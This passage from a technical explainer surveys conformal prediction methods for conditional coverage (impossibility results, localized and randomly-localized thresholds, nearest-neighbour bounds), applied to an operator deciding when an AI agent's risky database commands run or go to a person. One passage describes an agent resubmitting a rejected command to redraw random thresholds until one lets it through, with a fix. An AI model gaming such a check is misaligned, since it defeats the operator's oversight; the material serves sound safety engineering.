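| 0.001 | 99.995% | 4.06 | 19,999 |

For normal errors, the intervals at δ = 0.1 are 43% longer, which many users could accept. The increase is larger for distributions with heavier tails. The method is crude because it lengthens the interval at every state without identifying which states need it.

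Barber and colleagues also describe variants that add a coin flip. For a chosen number c between 0 and 1, each variant runs conformal prediction at error level cαδ, then returns the resulting set with probability (1 − α)/(1 − cα) and the empty set otherwise. By the argument above, the first step has coverage of at least 1 − cα in every large group, and multiplying this bound by the probability of keeping the set gives exactly 1 − α. At c = 1 there is no coin flip, which gives the easy method. At c = 0 the method returns either the set of all possible outcomes or the empty set. With c = 0.5 in the doctor's example, the first step runs at 99.75% and the coin flip discards 2.6% of the sets.

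Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better than this family. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that anyone could achieve at marginal coverage 1 − t if they knew the true distribution. Then for continuous states, every method with the large-group guarantee has an expected length of at least

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for the most favourable value of c. In the normal example the most favourable value is 1, so the lengths in the table are also the lower bound. And conformal prediction comes close to L when the model is accurate and the errors have the same distribution everywhere, so the easy method is then close to the best possible.

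### Why large groups are no easier

Barber and colleagues prove that a method with coverage in every large group of states must also have coverage in every large set of cases, including sets defined using the outcome. One such set is the 10% of patients whose changes in blood pressure were most surprising given their records. The method must cover 95% of those patients too, which requires very long intervals.

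To see why, we can draw a huge list of cases from P and treat the list as a population. If the states are continuous, no two cases on the list share a state. The states of the cases with surprising outcomes then form a group, and a case on the list belongs to it exactly when its outcome is surprising. The guarantee holds for every distribution, so it holds for draws from the list, and therefore for the surprising cases. Drawing from the list differs from drawing from P only if the same entry comes up twice. For a list of a billion cases and a sample of about 1,000, the chance of that is roughly 0.05%, and it shrinks as the list grows.

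Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate how demanding this is using normal errors with standard deviation 1. Someone who knows the distribution can predict the mean plus or minus 1.96 and be right 95% of the time at every state. But coverage is zero among the 5% of cases that fall outside these intervals. A method with the guarantee at δ = 0.05 therefore could not reliably return these intervals, even though they are ideal for this distribution.

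The same argument applies to an agent. Suppose 10% of all proposals are harmful, and the operator asks that at most 5% of proposals be both executed and harmful in every group that makes up at least 10% of proposals. The harmful proposals are then a large enough set of cases, so the agent may act on at most 5% of them. The operator's limit on P(acted and harmful) within groups of states therefore implies an equally strict limit on P(acted given harmful). If 100 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, the agent could run at most five of them on average. Of the three controllers compared earlier, only C, the most cautious, stays within this limit.

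Stating the tolerance differently doesn't help. An operator might accept coverage below 1 − α at some states, provided their total probability is at most δ. A method with the large-group guarantee already meets this condition, since otherwise the badly covered states would form a large group with too many errors. The converse also holds with somewhat different values of α and δ, and Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the proof as an exercise.

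### Balls and other simple groups

A patient has more reason to care whether the predictions are right for patients like her than for a group assembled from surprising cases all over the population. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to a chosen class of sets, such as all balls. A ball contains every state within some distance of a centre. The predictions must then have coverage of at least 1 − α in every ball that contains at least a share δ of the population.

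Their method computes a threshold for every set in the class and uses the worst one:

1. Keep the sets that contain enough calibration cases. The minimum is slightly below δn, to allow for chance. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 it is 63 cases.
2. In each of these sets, compute the usual conformal threshold from the calibration cases inside it, at a level stricter by 1/n.
3. For a new state x, take the largest threshold of all the sets that contain x.

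For any set in the class that has probability at least δ, the chance that it contains too few calibration cases to be kept is at most 1/n. If it is kept, the threshold at every state inside it is at least as large as the set's own threshold. By the rank argument, the set's own threshold fails with probability at most α − 1/n, so the total chance of failure is at most α. For an agent that acts below a threshold on its risk score, the corresponding rule uses the lowest threshold among the kept sets that contain the proposal, so a command runs only if its score is below the threshold of every sufficiently large neighbourhood around it.

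This guarantee holds at any sample size and for any class of sets. Whether the thresholds are useful depends on how finely the class can pick out cases. The standard measure of this is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. A class of sets *shatters* a collection of points if, for every selection from those points, some set in the class contains the selected points and none of the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection that the class can shatter. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. Balls in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1.

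Shattering matters because the argument about surprising cases works only if the class includes a set that contains all of those cases and no others. Barber and colleagues formalize this in two theorems.

The negative one concerns rich classes. If the class shatters almost every collection of 2n + 2 points, where n is the number of past cases including those used for training, the lower bound on interval length returns in full. The number comes from the proof, which has to separate n + 1 surprising cases from n + 1 others. For balls, this happens once the state has at least 2n + 1 dimensions. With 1,000 past cases that means 2,001 dimensions, and the embeddings that language models use to represent text can be that long. (The theorem assumes a slightly stronger guarantee, one that holds for all exchangeable data. For a guarantee that covers only independent draws, Barber and colleagues need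 a VC dimension far above n².)

The positive theorem concerns simple classes. If the VC dimension V is well below δn/log²(n), where n now counts only calibration cases, the worst-case thresholds are close to those the same rule would give if the true distribution were known. "Close" means α is off by at most a constant times √(V log²(n)/(δn)), with a similar error in δ.

The paper doesn't give the constants, and the bound is informative only with a lot of data. If the constant is 1, then for balls in ten dimensions with δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error in α of 0.38 with 100,000 calibration cases, far larger than a typical α. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about ten million cases. The method may well do better in practice than this bound implies.

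The worst-case rule is cautious even with unlimited data, because a safe state near a dangerous region shares some large ball with it and is given that ball's threshold. Barber and colleagues show that their intervals approach the shortest possible length when the model is accurate and its errors have the same distribution at every state, but a single threshold would work just as well in that case. Finding the largest threshold over all balls is also computationally demanding, and they leave an efficient method as an open question.

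Coverage for balls is still an average over each ball. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, suppose that 0.5% of all proposals lie close together and are all harmful, while everything around them is safe. The guarantee applies only to balls containing at least 10% of all proposals, so at most 5% of the proposals in any such ball are harmful. The agent could therefore run every harmful proposal without violating the guarantee.

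### Three ways out

The impossibility proof works only if states are continuous, every distribution is allowed, and coverage must hold at every state. Dropping any one of these conditions makes a useful guarantee possible.

**States that recur exactly.** If a state has positive probability, the operator can calibrate only on past cases in that same state. The rank argument then gives coverage at that state with no further assumptions. At α = 5% this requires at least 19 earlier cases in the state, so for a state that makes up one proposal in 1,000, the operator needs about 19,000 calibration cases in all. This suits an agent that runs the same few maintenance commands every night. Recording less about each state makes states recur more often, but r(x, a) then averages over whatever the record omits. If the remaining states are continuous and have positive total probability, a method that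 guarantees conditional coverage at every state still returns infinite intervals with positive probability.

**Smoothness.** If the distribution of outcomes changes only gradually from one state to the next, nearby cases are evidence about the present one, and a sufficiently narrow pocket of danger among safe states is impossible. Lei and Wasserman divide the states into small cells and calibrate within each. Under smoothness conditions, coverage at each state approaches the target as the calibration set grows and the cells shrink. Average coverage within each cell holds without these conditions, so the operator keeps that guarantee even if the smoothness assumption is wrong. Calibration data alone can't confirm the assumption, for the same reason they can't distinguish P from P′.

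The operator can ask for coverage over a limited class of sets chosen in advance, such as fixed groups or balls in a few dimensions. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, show that most of the relaxed guarantees in the literature limit a weighted average of the error rates at different states, for every weighting in some class. If the class contains all non-negative weightings, the guarantee is conditional coverage again, and the impossibility theorem applies. A weighting that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it gives coverage for that group, and one that fades with distance from a chosen state gives a softer kind of local coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes weighted guarantees as a way to bypass the impossibility result "partially". But a danger confined to very few states barely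 affects any of the averages unless one of the weightings is concentrated on those states.

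## How is a nearest-neighbour threshold computed, and does it keep the average guarantee?

For each new case, a nearest-neighbour threshold uses the most similar past cases as the calibration group, instead of a group the operator defined in advance. The calculation for the database agent runs as follows.

1. Turn each state and proposed command into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar cases lie close together. The operator must fix the embedding and the measure of distance before using the calibration outcomes.
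2. For a new proposal, find the k nearest calibration cases.
3. Sort their nonconformity scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold.
4. Form the prediction set as before, and act only if it is exactly {no harm}.

With k = 19 and α = 0.05, (1 − α)(k + 1) = 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 neighbouring scores. Suppose the agent proposes to delete an old log table, and the model gives this a risk score of 0.12. As before, "harm" then scores 0.88 and "no harm" 0.12. If the largest score among the neighbours is 0.21, the set is {no harm} and the agent runs the command. Now suppose the agent proposes to delete a billing table, also with a risk score of 0.12, but one of the neighbours is a harmful command with a risk score of only 0.09 and therefore a nonconformity score of 0.91. The threshold is then at least 0.91, so the set contains both outcomes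 and the agent defers. A single threshold would have produced the same set for both proposals, because their risk scores are equal.

With 18 neighbours, (1 − α)(k + 1) is 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There are only 18 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the agent always defers. The largest of the 18 scores would be too low a threshold, because a new score from the same distribution falls at or below it with probability 18/19, or 94.7%, which is less than the required 95%.

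Conformal risk control also has a local version. With 19 neighbours and α = 0.05, under the rule from the phone-agent example, no harmful neighbour can score below the threshold τ, so τ is the lowest risk score of any harmful neighbour. For the billing table, τ is at most 0.09.

### Weights in place of a fixed number of neighbours

The choice of k nearest neighbours is one example of a *localizer*, a function W(x, x′) that gives calibration cases near the new state x more weight. Guan (2019), in *Conformal prediction with localization*, brought localizers into conformal prediction. Each calibration case receives the share

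wᵢ = W(x, Xᵢ) / (W(x, X₁) + … + W(x, Xₙ) + W(x, x)),

and the new case receives the remaining share, wₙ₊₁. The threshold is the smallest number t for which the calibration cases with scores up to t have a total share of at least 1 − α. If no number is large enough, the threshold is infinite. In effect the new case's own share sits at a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown. This point mass at infinity does the work of the "+ 1" in the unweighted formula.

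If W is 1 for the k nearest cases and the new case, and 0 for all others, every share is 1/(k + 1) and the result is the rule above. If W is 1 everywhere, the result is split conformal prediction. A *box* localizer gives weight 1 to every case within a distance h. Smoother localizers give less weight to cases farther away, using a function of distance d such as exp(−d/h) or the bell curve exp(−d²/2h²). The number h is the *bandwidth*, and a smaller h makes the threshold more local.

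The threshold is finite only if the new case's share of the total weight is at most α. When W(x, x) = 1 and α = 0.05, the weights of the calibration cases must add up to at least 19, which takes 19 cases at full weight or 38 at half weight.

When a proposal is unlike anything in the calibration set, a rule with a fixed h finds too few neighbours, so the threshold is infinite and the agent defers. A rule with a fixed k of at least 19 uses the k nearest cases however distant they are, so the threshold stays finite even if those cases barely resemble the proposal. An operator who prefers a fixed k would benefit from adding a maximum distance.

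In *Localized Conformal Prediction*, Guan (2021) chooses h using only the training data. She aims for short, stable prediction intervals and limits the share that can be infinite. She also builds the distance from an estimate of how the typical size of the score varies, so that it emphasises the features that matter for the threshold. An embedding made for another purpose, such as text search, may place two commands close together because their wording is similar, even though one is far more dangerous.

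### How the plain rule loses average coverage

The rank argument behind marginal coverage treats all n + 1 cases alike. The plain local rule breaks this symmetry by centring the neighbourhood on the new case. Guan proves that average coverage can then fall above or below the target.

Coverage is too high when the localizer gives too little weight to the calibration cases. If h is so small that the weights, including the new case's own, add up to less than 1/α for 99% of new cases, the threshold is infinite for those cases. Coverage is then at least 99%, and the agent defers on at least 99% of proposals.

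Coverage that is too low is the greater danger. Guan's example has states at a central point and at 2p satellites around it, one unit away in each direction along each of p axes. At the centre the model is always exactly right, so the score is 0. At a satellite the score is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For a 90% target, she makes the centre nine times as common as any single satellite. The localizer at a satellite gives equal weight to cases at that satellite and at the centre, and none to the other satellites. (A box with a radius of 1.2 does this.)

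Nine tenths of the cases in a satellite's neighbourhood are therefore central ones with a score of 0, and the 90th percentile falls right at the edge of this block of zeros. As the calibration set grows, the threshold at each satellite shrinks to 0, and coverage there vanishes. Only the central cases remain covered. Their share of the population, and hence the average coverage, is

0.9 / (0.9 + 2p × 0.1).

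With p = 10 this is 0.9/2.9, or 31%, against a target of 90%. It is 82% with p = 1 and 4% with p = 100.

Using nearest neighbours does not prevent the failure. With 1,000 calibration cases and p = 10, about 34 cases lie at each satellite and 310 at the centre. Guan's nearest-neighbour localizer includes every case tied with the k-th neighbour, so any k from about 50 to 300 gives a satellite the same mixture of its own 34 cases and the centre's 310. Setting k = 19 would solve the problem here, since all 19 neighbours would come from the satellite itself. But the failure would return in a distribution made up of many smaller stars of this kind, each with only a few dozen calibration cases.

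The same arrangement can mislead an agent. Suppose the centre is a routine command that never causes harm, and the satellites are 20 unusual variants that each cause harm 40% of the time. The model gives all 21 commands the same risk score. Only 4% of the cases in each variant's neighbourhood are harmful, which is within a 5% limit, so with enough calibration data the agent runs everything. Since the variants make up 69% of proposals, 27.6% of all proposals are executed and cause harm. A single threshold computed from the whole calibration set would have prevented this, because 27.6% of the cases in that set are harmful, which is over the limit.

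Guan shows that the plain rule's threshold at x covers, with probability at least 1 − α, a *hypothetical* case whose state is drawn at random from the neighbourhood of x, with nearer states more likely. At a satellite, nine out of ten such cases lie at the centre, so this guarantee is no use to an operator whose actual case is at the satellite.

### Guan's repair

Guan restores the average by changing the quantile level. Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, prove that her method is equivalent to a simple procedure based on ranks:

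1. Assume provisionally that the new case has outcome y, and compute its score.
2. For each of the n + 1 cases, centre the localizer on *that* case and add up the shares of all cases with strictly lower scores. Call the total its *local rank*. It is close to 1 when the score is high for its neighbourhood.
3. Keep y in the prediction set if the new case's local rank is no larger than the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of all n + 1 local ranks.

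Each case, including the new one, is now at the centre of its own neighbourhood when its local rank is computed, so the local ranks are exchangeable and the usual proof applies. Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α for independent draws from any distribution. The localizer may depend on the whole collection of states as long as their order doesn't matter, so it can use nearest neighbours.

In Guan's formulation, the method finds the smallest quantile level at which at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases fall within their own local thresholds. It then uses this retuned level instead of 1 − α at the new state. In the star example with p = 10, the retuned level is about 98.6%. The threshold at each satellite rises from 0 to 0.855, which gives coverage of 85.5% there, 100% at the centre and 90% on average. A single threshold for all states would also have been 0.855, so in this example retuning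 restores the average coverage that localizing lost, but does no better than not localizing at all.

The method takes more computation because it needs the weights between all pairs of calibration cases, which is 100 million weights for 10,000 cases. After sorting these, Guan's method can find the threshold for a new case in time roughly proportional to n log n, where n is the number of calibration cases, without trying every possible outcome. That shortcut matters less for harm, which has only two outcomes to try.

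In her 2019 paper, she tested a slightly more cautious version that used nearest neighbours, with 500 simulated calibration cases and 1,000 repetitions. The noise was either constant or varied with the state. For a 95% target, coverage was between 94% and 96% whether the method used 40 neighbours or all 500. The intervals followed the changes in noise much more closely with 40 neighbours.

The later paper used 1,000 calibration cases, states drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and a localizer that gives less weight to more distant cases. Average coverage was 94% or 95% in every setting. The table gives the average length of the finite intervals, with the bandwidth chosen automatically.

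| Spread of the noise at state x | Single threshold | Guan's method |
|---|---|---|
| follows sin x | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| follows cos x | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| grows as the square root of the distance from 0 | 4.26 | 3.15 |
| constant | 3.81 | 3.86 |

Localizing thus shortened the intervals where the noise varied and did almost no harm where it didn't. When Guan tried 20 fixed bandwidths in each setting, average coverage stayed between 94% and 95%, but the smallest bandwidths produced many infinite intervals. In the square-root setting, 29% of intervals were infinite at the smallest bandwidth. For states with finite intervals at every bandwidth, the average length was 1.88 at the smallest bandwidth and 4.19 at the largest.

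A better score can do much of what localizing does. In a second simulation, with states spread evenly between −2 and 2, Guan compared the plain prediction error with a score based on predicted quantiles, which already allows for larger errors where the noise is larger. In the three settings with varying noise, localizing cut the average interval length by 13% to 23% with the plain error, but barely changed it with the quantile score, because those intervals were already about as short.

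The quantile score didn't always do as well on real data. On one of two datasets of Facebook comment counts, the average interval length was 1.12 with a single threshold on the plain error, 0.74 with the quantile score and 0.66 with the localized plain error. These figures cover only cases where every method gave a finite interval. Guan reports average coverage and length in these tests, which don't show whether coverage was right for particular kinds of case.

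### Calibration when the mix of cases has changed

Hore and Barber's repair builds on *weighted conformal prediction*, which Ryan Tibshirani and co-authors introduced in 2019 for a different problem, *covariate shift*. In covariate shift, the calibration cases come from one mix of states and the new case from another, but the outcome probabilities at each state stay the same. Let g(x) be the frequency of state x in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. For example, if billing proposals rise from 5% to 10% of the total, g is 2 for billing proposals and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for the rest.

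If g is known, the rank argument needs only a small change. Imagine the n + 1 cases in a pile, with no record of which one is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, states that have become more common are more likely candidates, and the probability that case i is the new one is

g(Xᵢ) / (g(X₁) + … + g(Xₙ₊₁)).

The new score is therefore a random draw from the pile with these probabilities, so it is at or below the pile's weighted (1 − α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

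The operator can't compute this quantile because the pile includes the unknown new score. But the new score exceeds the quantile exactly when the cases with strictly lower scores have a total weight of at least 1 − α, and that total excludes the new case's own weight. The operator can therefore place that weight at a score of infinity without changing whether the set covers the true outcome. This gives the weighted threshold from earlier in this section, with g in place of the localizer.

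This also explains the plain local rule's odd guarantee. The weights W(x, Xᵢ) calibrate the rule for a new mix of states concentrated around x. The guarantee would hold for a case drawn from that mix, but the actual new case is at x.

### A neighbourhood around a random point

Hore and Barber reverse the construction. Their method, *randomly-localized conformal prediction*, has three steps:

1. Draw a random centre c near the new state x, with probability density W(x, c).
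2. Give each calibration case a weight proportional to W(Xᵢ, c), and the new case a weight proportional to W(x, c).
3. Compute the weighted threshold at the original level 1 − α, with the new case's weight at infinity.

With a bell-curve localizer, step 1 adds normal noise to the state. The only difference from the plain rule is that the weights depend on the distance to c instead of x.

Conditioning on the centre c shows why this restores the average guarantee. New states have some density p(x), and a state x leads to the centre c with density W(x, c). By Bayes' rule, the density of the new state given c is proportional to p(x) × W(x, c). The calibration states still follow p, because c was drawn without using them. This is a covariate shift with a known g, namely W(x, c) as a function of x, and the method is exactly weighted conformal prediction for that shift. Coverage is therefore at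 least 1 − α given any centre c, and so also on average over centres. The proof holds for independent draws from any distribution, and the method needs no retuning.

With the box localizer, for example, the method places a ball of radius h at random so that it contains the new state, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the calibration cases in the ball. The ball is no longer centred on the new case, which is just one of the cases inside it.

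The proof requires W to be fixed before calibration, so it doesn't cover a localizer based on the k nearest calibration cases. It does cover a similar method that uses *training* states. The operator finds the k training states nearest to the new proposal and picks one of them at random as the centre. The calibration group contains every calibration case that has this centre among its own k nearest training states. Given the centre, the new case and the group's members come from the same distribution, so the rank argument applies. The group's size varies, and at α = 0.05 the agent defers when the group has fewer than 19 cases.

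### What the random centre guarantees locally

Guan's method has no distribution-free guarantee for local groups of states. (Under smoothness assumptions, its coverage at each single state approaches the target as the calibration set grows.) Hore and Barber prove one for theirs. With a box localizer, for every distribution and every group B of states,

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ B) ≥ 1 − α − P(Xₙ₊₁ lies in B, within 2h of its edge) / P(Xₙ₊₁ ∈ B).

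The shortfall arises at the edge of the group, where the random ball can include cases from outside. If B is a ball of radius r in d dimensions, with states spread evenly through it, the shortfall is at most 1 − (1 − 2h/r)ᵈ. When h is a hundredth of r, this bound is about 4 percentage points in two dimensions and 18 in ten.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Those proofs use groups made up of surprising cases scattered across the population, so nearly all members lie near an edge of their group and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true of any group narrower than 2h. Making h smaller extends the guarantee to smaller groups, but then fewer calibration cases fall inside the random ball, and eventually every threshold is infinite.

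A similar bound holds for *unknown* shifts in the mix of states, provided the shift varies gradually between nearby states. Let g again be the ratio of new to old frequencies, which averages 1 over the old mix. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, coverage with a box localizer falls by at most hL. With h = 0.1 and L = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points. A surge in one narrow kind of request makes L very large, so the bound gives no protection.

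Hore and Barber also prove a high-probability guarantee, but it is weak at realistic sample sizes. If every random ball held about 1,000 calibration cases and 10% of calibration sets were allowed to fail, the bound would let the error rate exceed α by up to 43 percentage points.

### How the three methods compare in tests

Hore and Barber compared the plain rule, Guan's method and their own at a 90% target. For the two repaired methods, they used versions with a small extra randomization that makes average coverage exactly 90%, so neither could look better just by being more cautious.

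In a test with one-dimensional states, 2,000 calibration cases and 50 repetitions, the plain rule's average coverage was above or below the 90% target depending on the bandwidth, while both repaired methods met it. At small bandwidths, all three methods adapted their intervals to the local noise. Their intervals were too wide for rare states far from the centre, especially with Guan's method.

The local ranks in her method could explain this. A case's own share doesn't count towards its local rank, so an isolated case, whose own share is large, can't have a high local rank. Isolated cases are therefore almost always covered, and coverage in crowded regions must be below 90% to balance the average. With exactly k nearest neighbours, every case has the same share of its own neighbourhood, 1/(k + 1), so this particular distortion disappears.

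The next test used states with up to 50 dimensions and compared coverage in the inner and outer halves of the population. With the bandwidth fixed at 1.5, the random centre gave nearly equal coverage in the two halves except in the lowest dimensions, while coverage under Guan's method was severely uneven. This equality means little in the highest dimensions. A rough calculation for 50 dimensions suggests that the new case usually holds most of the weight itself. When it does, the randomized version returns all outcomes about 90% of the time and none otherwise, which is the useless method that satisfies conditional coverage trivially.

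Hore and Barber therefore repeated the test with bandwidths that kept the effective number of neighbours at 50. Except in the lowest dimensions, coverage in each half was then about 1 percentage point off target with the random centre and about 3 points off with Guan's method. This comparison did not include the option of using one threshold for all inputs. In their design, the noise becomes more similar in the two halves as dimensions are added, and by a rough calculation one threshold would be off by about 1 point in ten dimensions and half a point in 50. The test is good evidence that Guan's method can make coverage less even, but poor evidence that the random centre improves on not localizing at all.

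The results on their real dataset are more favourable to the random centre. The dataset contains 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, and the task is to predict the number of rings in the shell, which indicates age, from sex, three size measurements and weight. Hore and Barber used a third of the data for calibration and repeated the experiment over 50 random splits with three prediction models. The random centre gave about equal coverage for males, females and infants with all three models, whereas coverage under Guan's method differed widely between these groups for some models. At the smallest bandwidth, coverage stayed near 90% across shell lengths with the random centre but had clear highs and lows under Guan's method. The median interval was slightly shorter with the random centre at most bandwidths.

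### The price of randomness

Because the centre is random, the same case can get a different threshold each time. Hore and Barber measured how much an interval's length typically varies when only the centre changes. At small bandwidths, the variation was about 10% in the simulations and 10% to 20% for the abalones. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the worst case at 20% to 25%. They call this a potentially substantial limitation in practice.

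For an agent, a random centre causes a bigger problem than a longer or shorter interval, because the same command in the same state may run on one attempt and go to a person on the next. An agent that can resubmit a rejected command could also keep drawing new centres until one lets it through, and the guarantee doesn't cover the best of several draws. The operator can prevent this by storing the centre with the proposal and reusing it for every retry.

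Averaging over many centres is one way to remove the randomness, but it weakens the guarantee. For each possible outcome, the method computes the weighted share of cases whose scores are at least as high as that outcome's score, counting the new case itself, and keeps the outcome if the share exceeds α. Hore and Barber averaged this share over many draws before comparing it with α. The averaged version guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 90% for a 95% target. In their simulations, it covered far more than the target. They attribute this to its close resemblance to the plain rule, since averaging over centres near x produces weights that again centre on x. It is an open question whether another way of combining the draws could keep the guarantee without the randomness.

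## How close does a nearest-neighbour threshold come to coverage at a single state?

Guan's method and the random-centre method of Hore and Barber restore coverage on average over all cases. An operator also wants to know how far coverage can fall at the one state where the agent proposes to act. No useful method can guarantee coverage at every state for every distribution, so any answer needs an assumption about how fast outcomes change between nearby states. Let F(t | x) be the probability that a case at state x has a score of at most t, where x again includes the proposed command. The usual assumption is that F(t | x) changes by at most L per unit of distance, for every t.

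### The cost of unlike neighbours

If the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, the speed limit implies a bound on coverage at x. The proof adapts one by Bugni, Canay and Kim (2026) in *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics*.

1. Let R be the distance from x to the (k + 1)-th nearest calibration case. Given R, the k nearer cases are independent draws from the part of the population that lies within R of x.
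2. If the new case were one more draw from that part of the population, the rank argument would give coverage of at least 1 − α.
3. The new case is actually at x. For any threshold, the probability of covering a case at x differs from the average within R by at most LR. Coverage at x is therefore at least 1 − α − LR.

With α = 0.05, L = 0.5 and R = 0.04, coverage at x is at least 93%. The bound holds for the radius that the operator observes, so an operator who is willing to assume a value for L can compute LR for each proposal and defer when it is too large. (One method for debating language models instead estimates the bias from data and corrects for it.)

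With a yes-or-no outcome, the speed limit on how the score distribution changes between states fails if each neighbour keeps the score computed at its own state. A harmless outcome's nonconformity score equals the model's risk score, so it might be 0.12 at one state and 0.13 at a nearby one. If harm is rare at both states, nearly all scores at the first are below 0.125 and none at the second are, however close the two states are.

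Bugni and colleagues avoid this by scoring every neighbour's outcome as if it had occurred at the new state. If the new proposal has a risk score of 0.12, each harmless neighbour scores 0.12 and each harmful one 0.88, so the threshold depends only on how many neighbours were harmful. With k = 19 and α = 0.05, the agent acts if no neighbour was harmful and defers otherwise. The speed limit now applies to the risk r(x, a) itself. However, the rule ignores the neighbours' own risk scores, and it uses the model's score for the new proposal only to defer when that score is above 0.5.

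### The cost of too few neighbours

Choosing the smallest k that gives a finite threshold minimises LR, because the nearest few neighbours lie closer to the state than a larger set would. But the bound averages over calibration sets, and with few neighbours the decision depends heavily on which set the operator collected.

The table applies the counting rule at α = 0.05 to two commands, one with a 10% risk of harm and one with a 1% risk. It assumes that all neighbours have the same risk as the command. The last two columns show how far the neighbourhood extends when 10,000 calibration cases are spread evenly over a cube with side 1.

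| Neighbours k | Harmful neighbours allowed | Chance of acting at 10% risk | Chance of acting at 1% risk | Side of the cube holding k cases, 2 dimensions | Same, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 13.5% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 59 | 2 | 5.7% | 98% | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 199 | 9 | 0.4% | over 99.9% | 0.14 | 0.68 |

With 19 neighbours and a tolerated risk of 5%, the threshold allows a command with a 10% risk in 13.5% of calibration sets, and blocks a command with a 1% risk in about one in six. The guarantee permits this because it averages over calibration sets. The chance that the riskier command is allowed and then fails is 10% × 13.5%, or about 1.4%, which is below the 5% tolerance.

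For continuous scores, the noise takes the form of a coverage that varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/k). At α = 0.05 the typical gap for one calibration set is therefore roughly

0.22/√k + LR,

where R grows with k. Suppose the states are spread evenly over a line of length 1, with L = 0.5 and 10,000 calibration cases. With 19 neighbours, the noise is about 5 percentage points and the bias is negligible. With 2,000 neighbours, the noise is half a point, but the bias can reach 5 points. About 400 neighbours balance the two, at roughly 1 point each.

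In d dimensions, the share of cases within R of a state is proportional to R^d, so R is proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Ignoring constants, the noise and the bias are equal when 1/√k = (k/n)^(1/d). Solving for k gives k = n^(2/(d+2)), and the gap is then of order n^(−1/(d+2)).

### What dimension does to a neighbourhood

To halve a gap of order n^(−1/(d+2)), the operator needs 2^(d+2) times as many calibration cases. That is 8 times as many in one dimension, 16 in two, 4,096 in ten and about 4.5 quadrillion in fifty.

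Nearest neighbours become less similar to the new case as the number of features grows. If cases are spread evenly over a cube with side 1, a smaller cube that holds 1% of them has side 0.01 in one dimension, 0.1 in two, 0.63 in ten and 0.91 in fifty. With fifty features, the nearest 1% of cases span 91% of the range of every feature, so they are hardly more like the new case than any others.

Using fewer neighbours doesn't solve this. In ten dimensions, going from 199 neighbours to 19 shrinks the side of the cube only from 0.68 to 0.53. With L = 0.5 and distance measured along the feature that differs most, the bias at a central state with 19 neighbours can be as large as 13 percentage points, compared with 1 point in two dimensions. If all constants are 1, the balanced choice of k in ten dimensions is n^(1/6), which reaches the minimum of 19 neighbours only when n is 47 million.

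Embeddings of text can have thousands of dimensions, though real cases may vary along only a few of them. The bound LR depends on the radius and not directly on d, so the operator can measure how far away the neighbours are. If the 19th neighbour is almost as far away as a randomly chosen case, the threshold is not really local.

### From limits to finite samples

Older results are asymptotic. Guan proves that coverage at each state approaches the target, assuming smoothness and a bandwidth that shrinks slowly enough for the number of cases in the neighbourhood to keep growing. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (Lugosi and Matabuena, 2025) describes a nearest-neighbour method published by Györfi and Walk in 2019. Given the data collected, the method's coverage at a state converges to the target at the best rate possible without a parametric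 model. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* shows that the coverage of a k-nearest-neighbour threshold converges if the score distribution at the state is continuous and strictly increasing near the correct threshold.

Lugosi and Matabuena also propose a nearest-neighbour method that needs no smoothness assumption. They measure its error at each state as the probability that the outcome falls in exactly one of the estimated and ideal sets, then average over states. They prove that this average error goes to zero as the data grow, but it can become small while coverage stays poor at some states. The method also lacks the usual finite-sample guarantee of marginal coverage.

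An operator with 10,000 cases can't tell from these limits how large the gap is. Three papers from 2026 give bounds for a given sample size, but they leave the constants unspecified.

**The nearest-neighbour bound.** Bugni and colleagues compare the k neighbouring outcomes with an "ideal experiment", k outcomes drawn at exactly the state x. They assume that the density of states is positive at x and changes at a limited rate nearby, and that the possible states fill at least a fixed share of every small ball around x. They also require the outcome distribution to vary smoothly at x, in a sense called quadratic mean differentiability. It means that the square root of the outcome density is well approximated by a straight line for small changes in the state. Coverage at x is then at least

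1 − α − C √k (k/n)^(1/d)

for some constant C that may depend on x. The factor √k arises because small differences between the real and the ideal experiment accumulate over the k outcomes. For prediction sets, they remove it by comparing only the new outcome with a draw from the neighbourhood, as in the argument above. The shortfall is then of order (k/n)^(1/d), so for coverage averaged over calibration sets, it is enough that k becomes a vanishing share of n.

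Bugni and colleagues' theorem also covers states at the edge of the possible range, which a result in a 2010 monograph by Falk, Hüsler and Reiss excludes. Suppose the risk of deleting a table rises steadily with its size. Around a medium-sized table, the larger neighbours are riskier and the smaller ones safer, and the differences largely cancel. The 2010 result relies on this cancellation and, under stronger smoothness conditions, gives an error that shrinks with the square of the radius. An empty table has only larger neighbours, so the differences don't cancel. Bugni and colleagues construct an example at such an edge where the error shrinks no faster than the radius.

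**The unified theory.** Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, bound the gap in both directions, so the result also limits how far coverage can exceed the target. They divide it into three parts:

- the error in estimating the score,
- the noise from a finite calibration set, and
- the mismatch between the threshold that the method aims for and the correct one at x.

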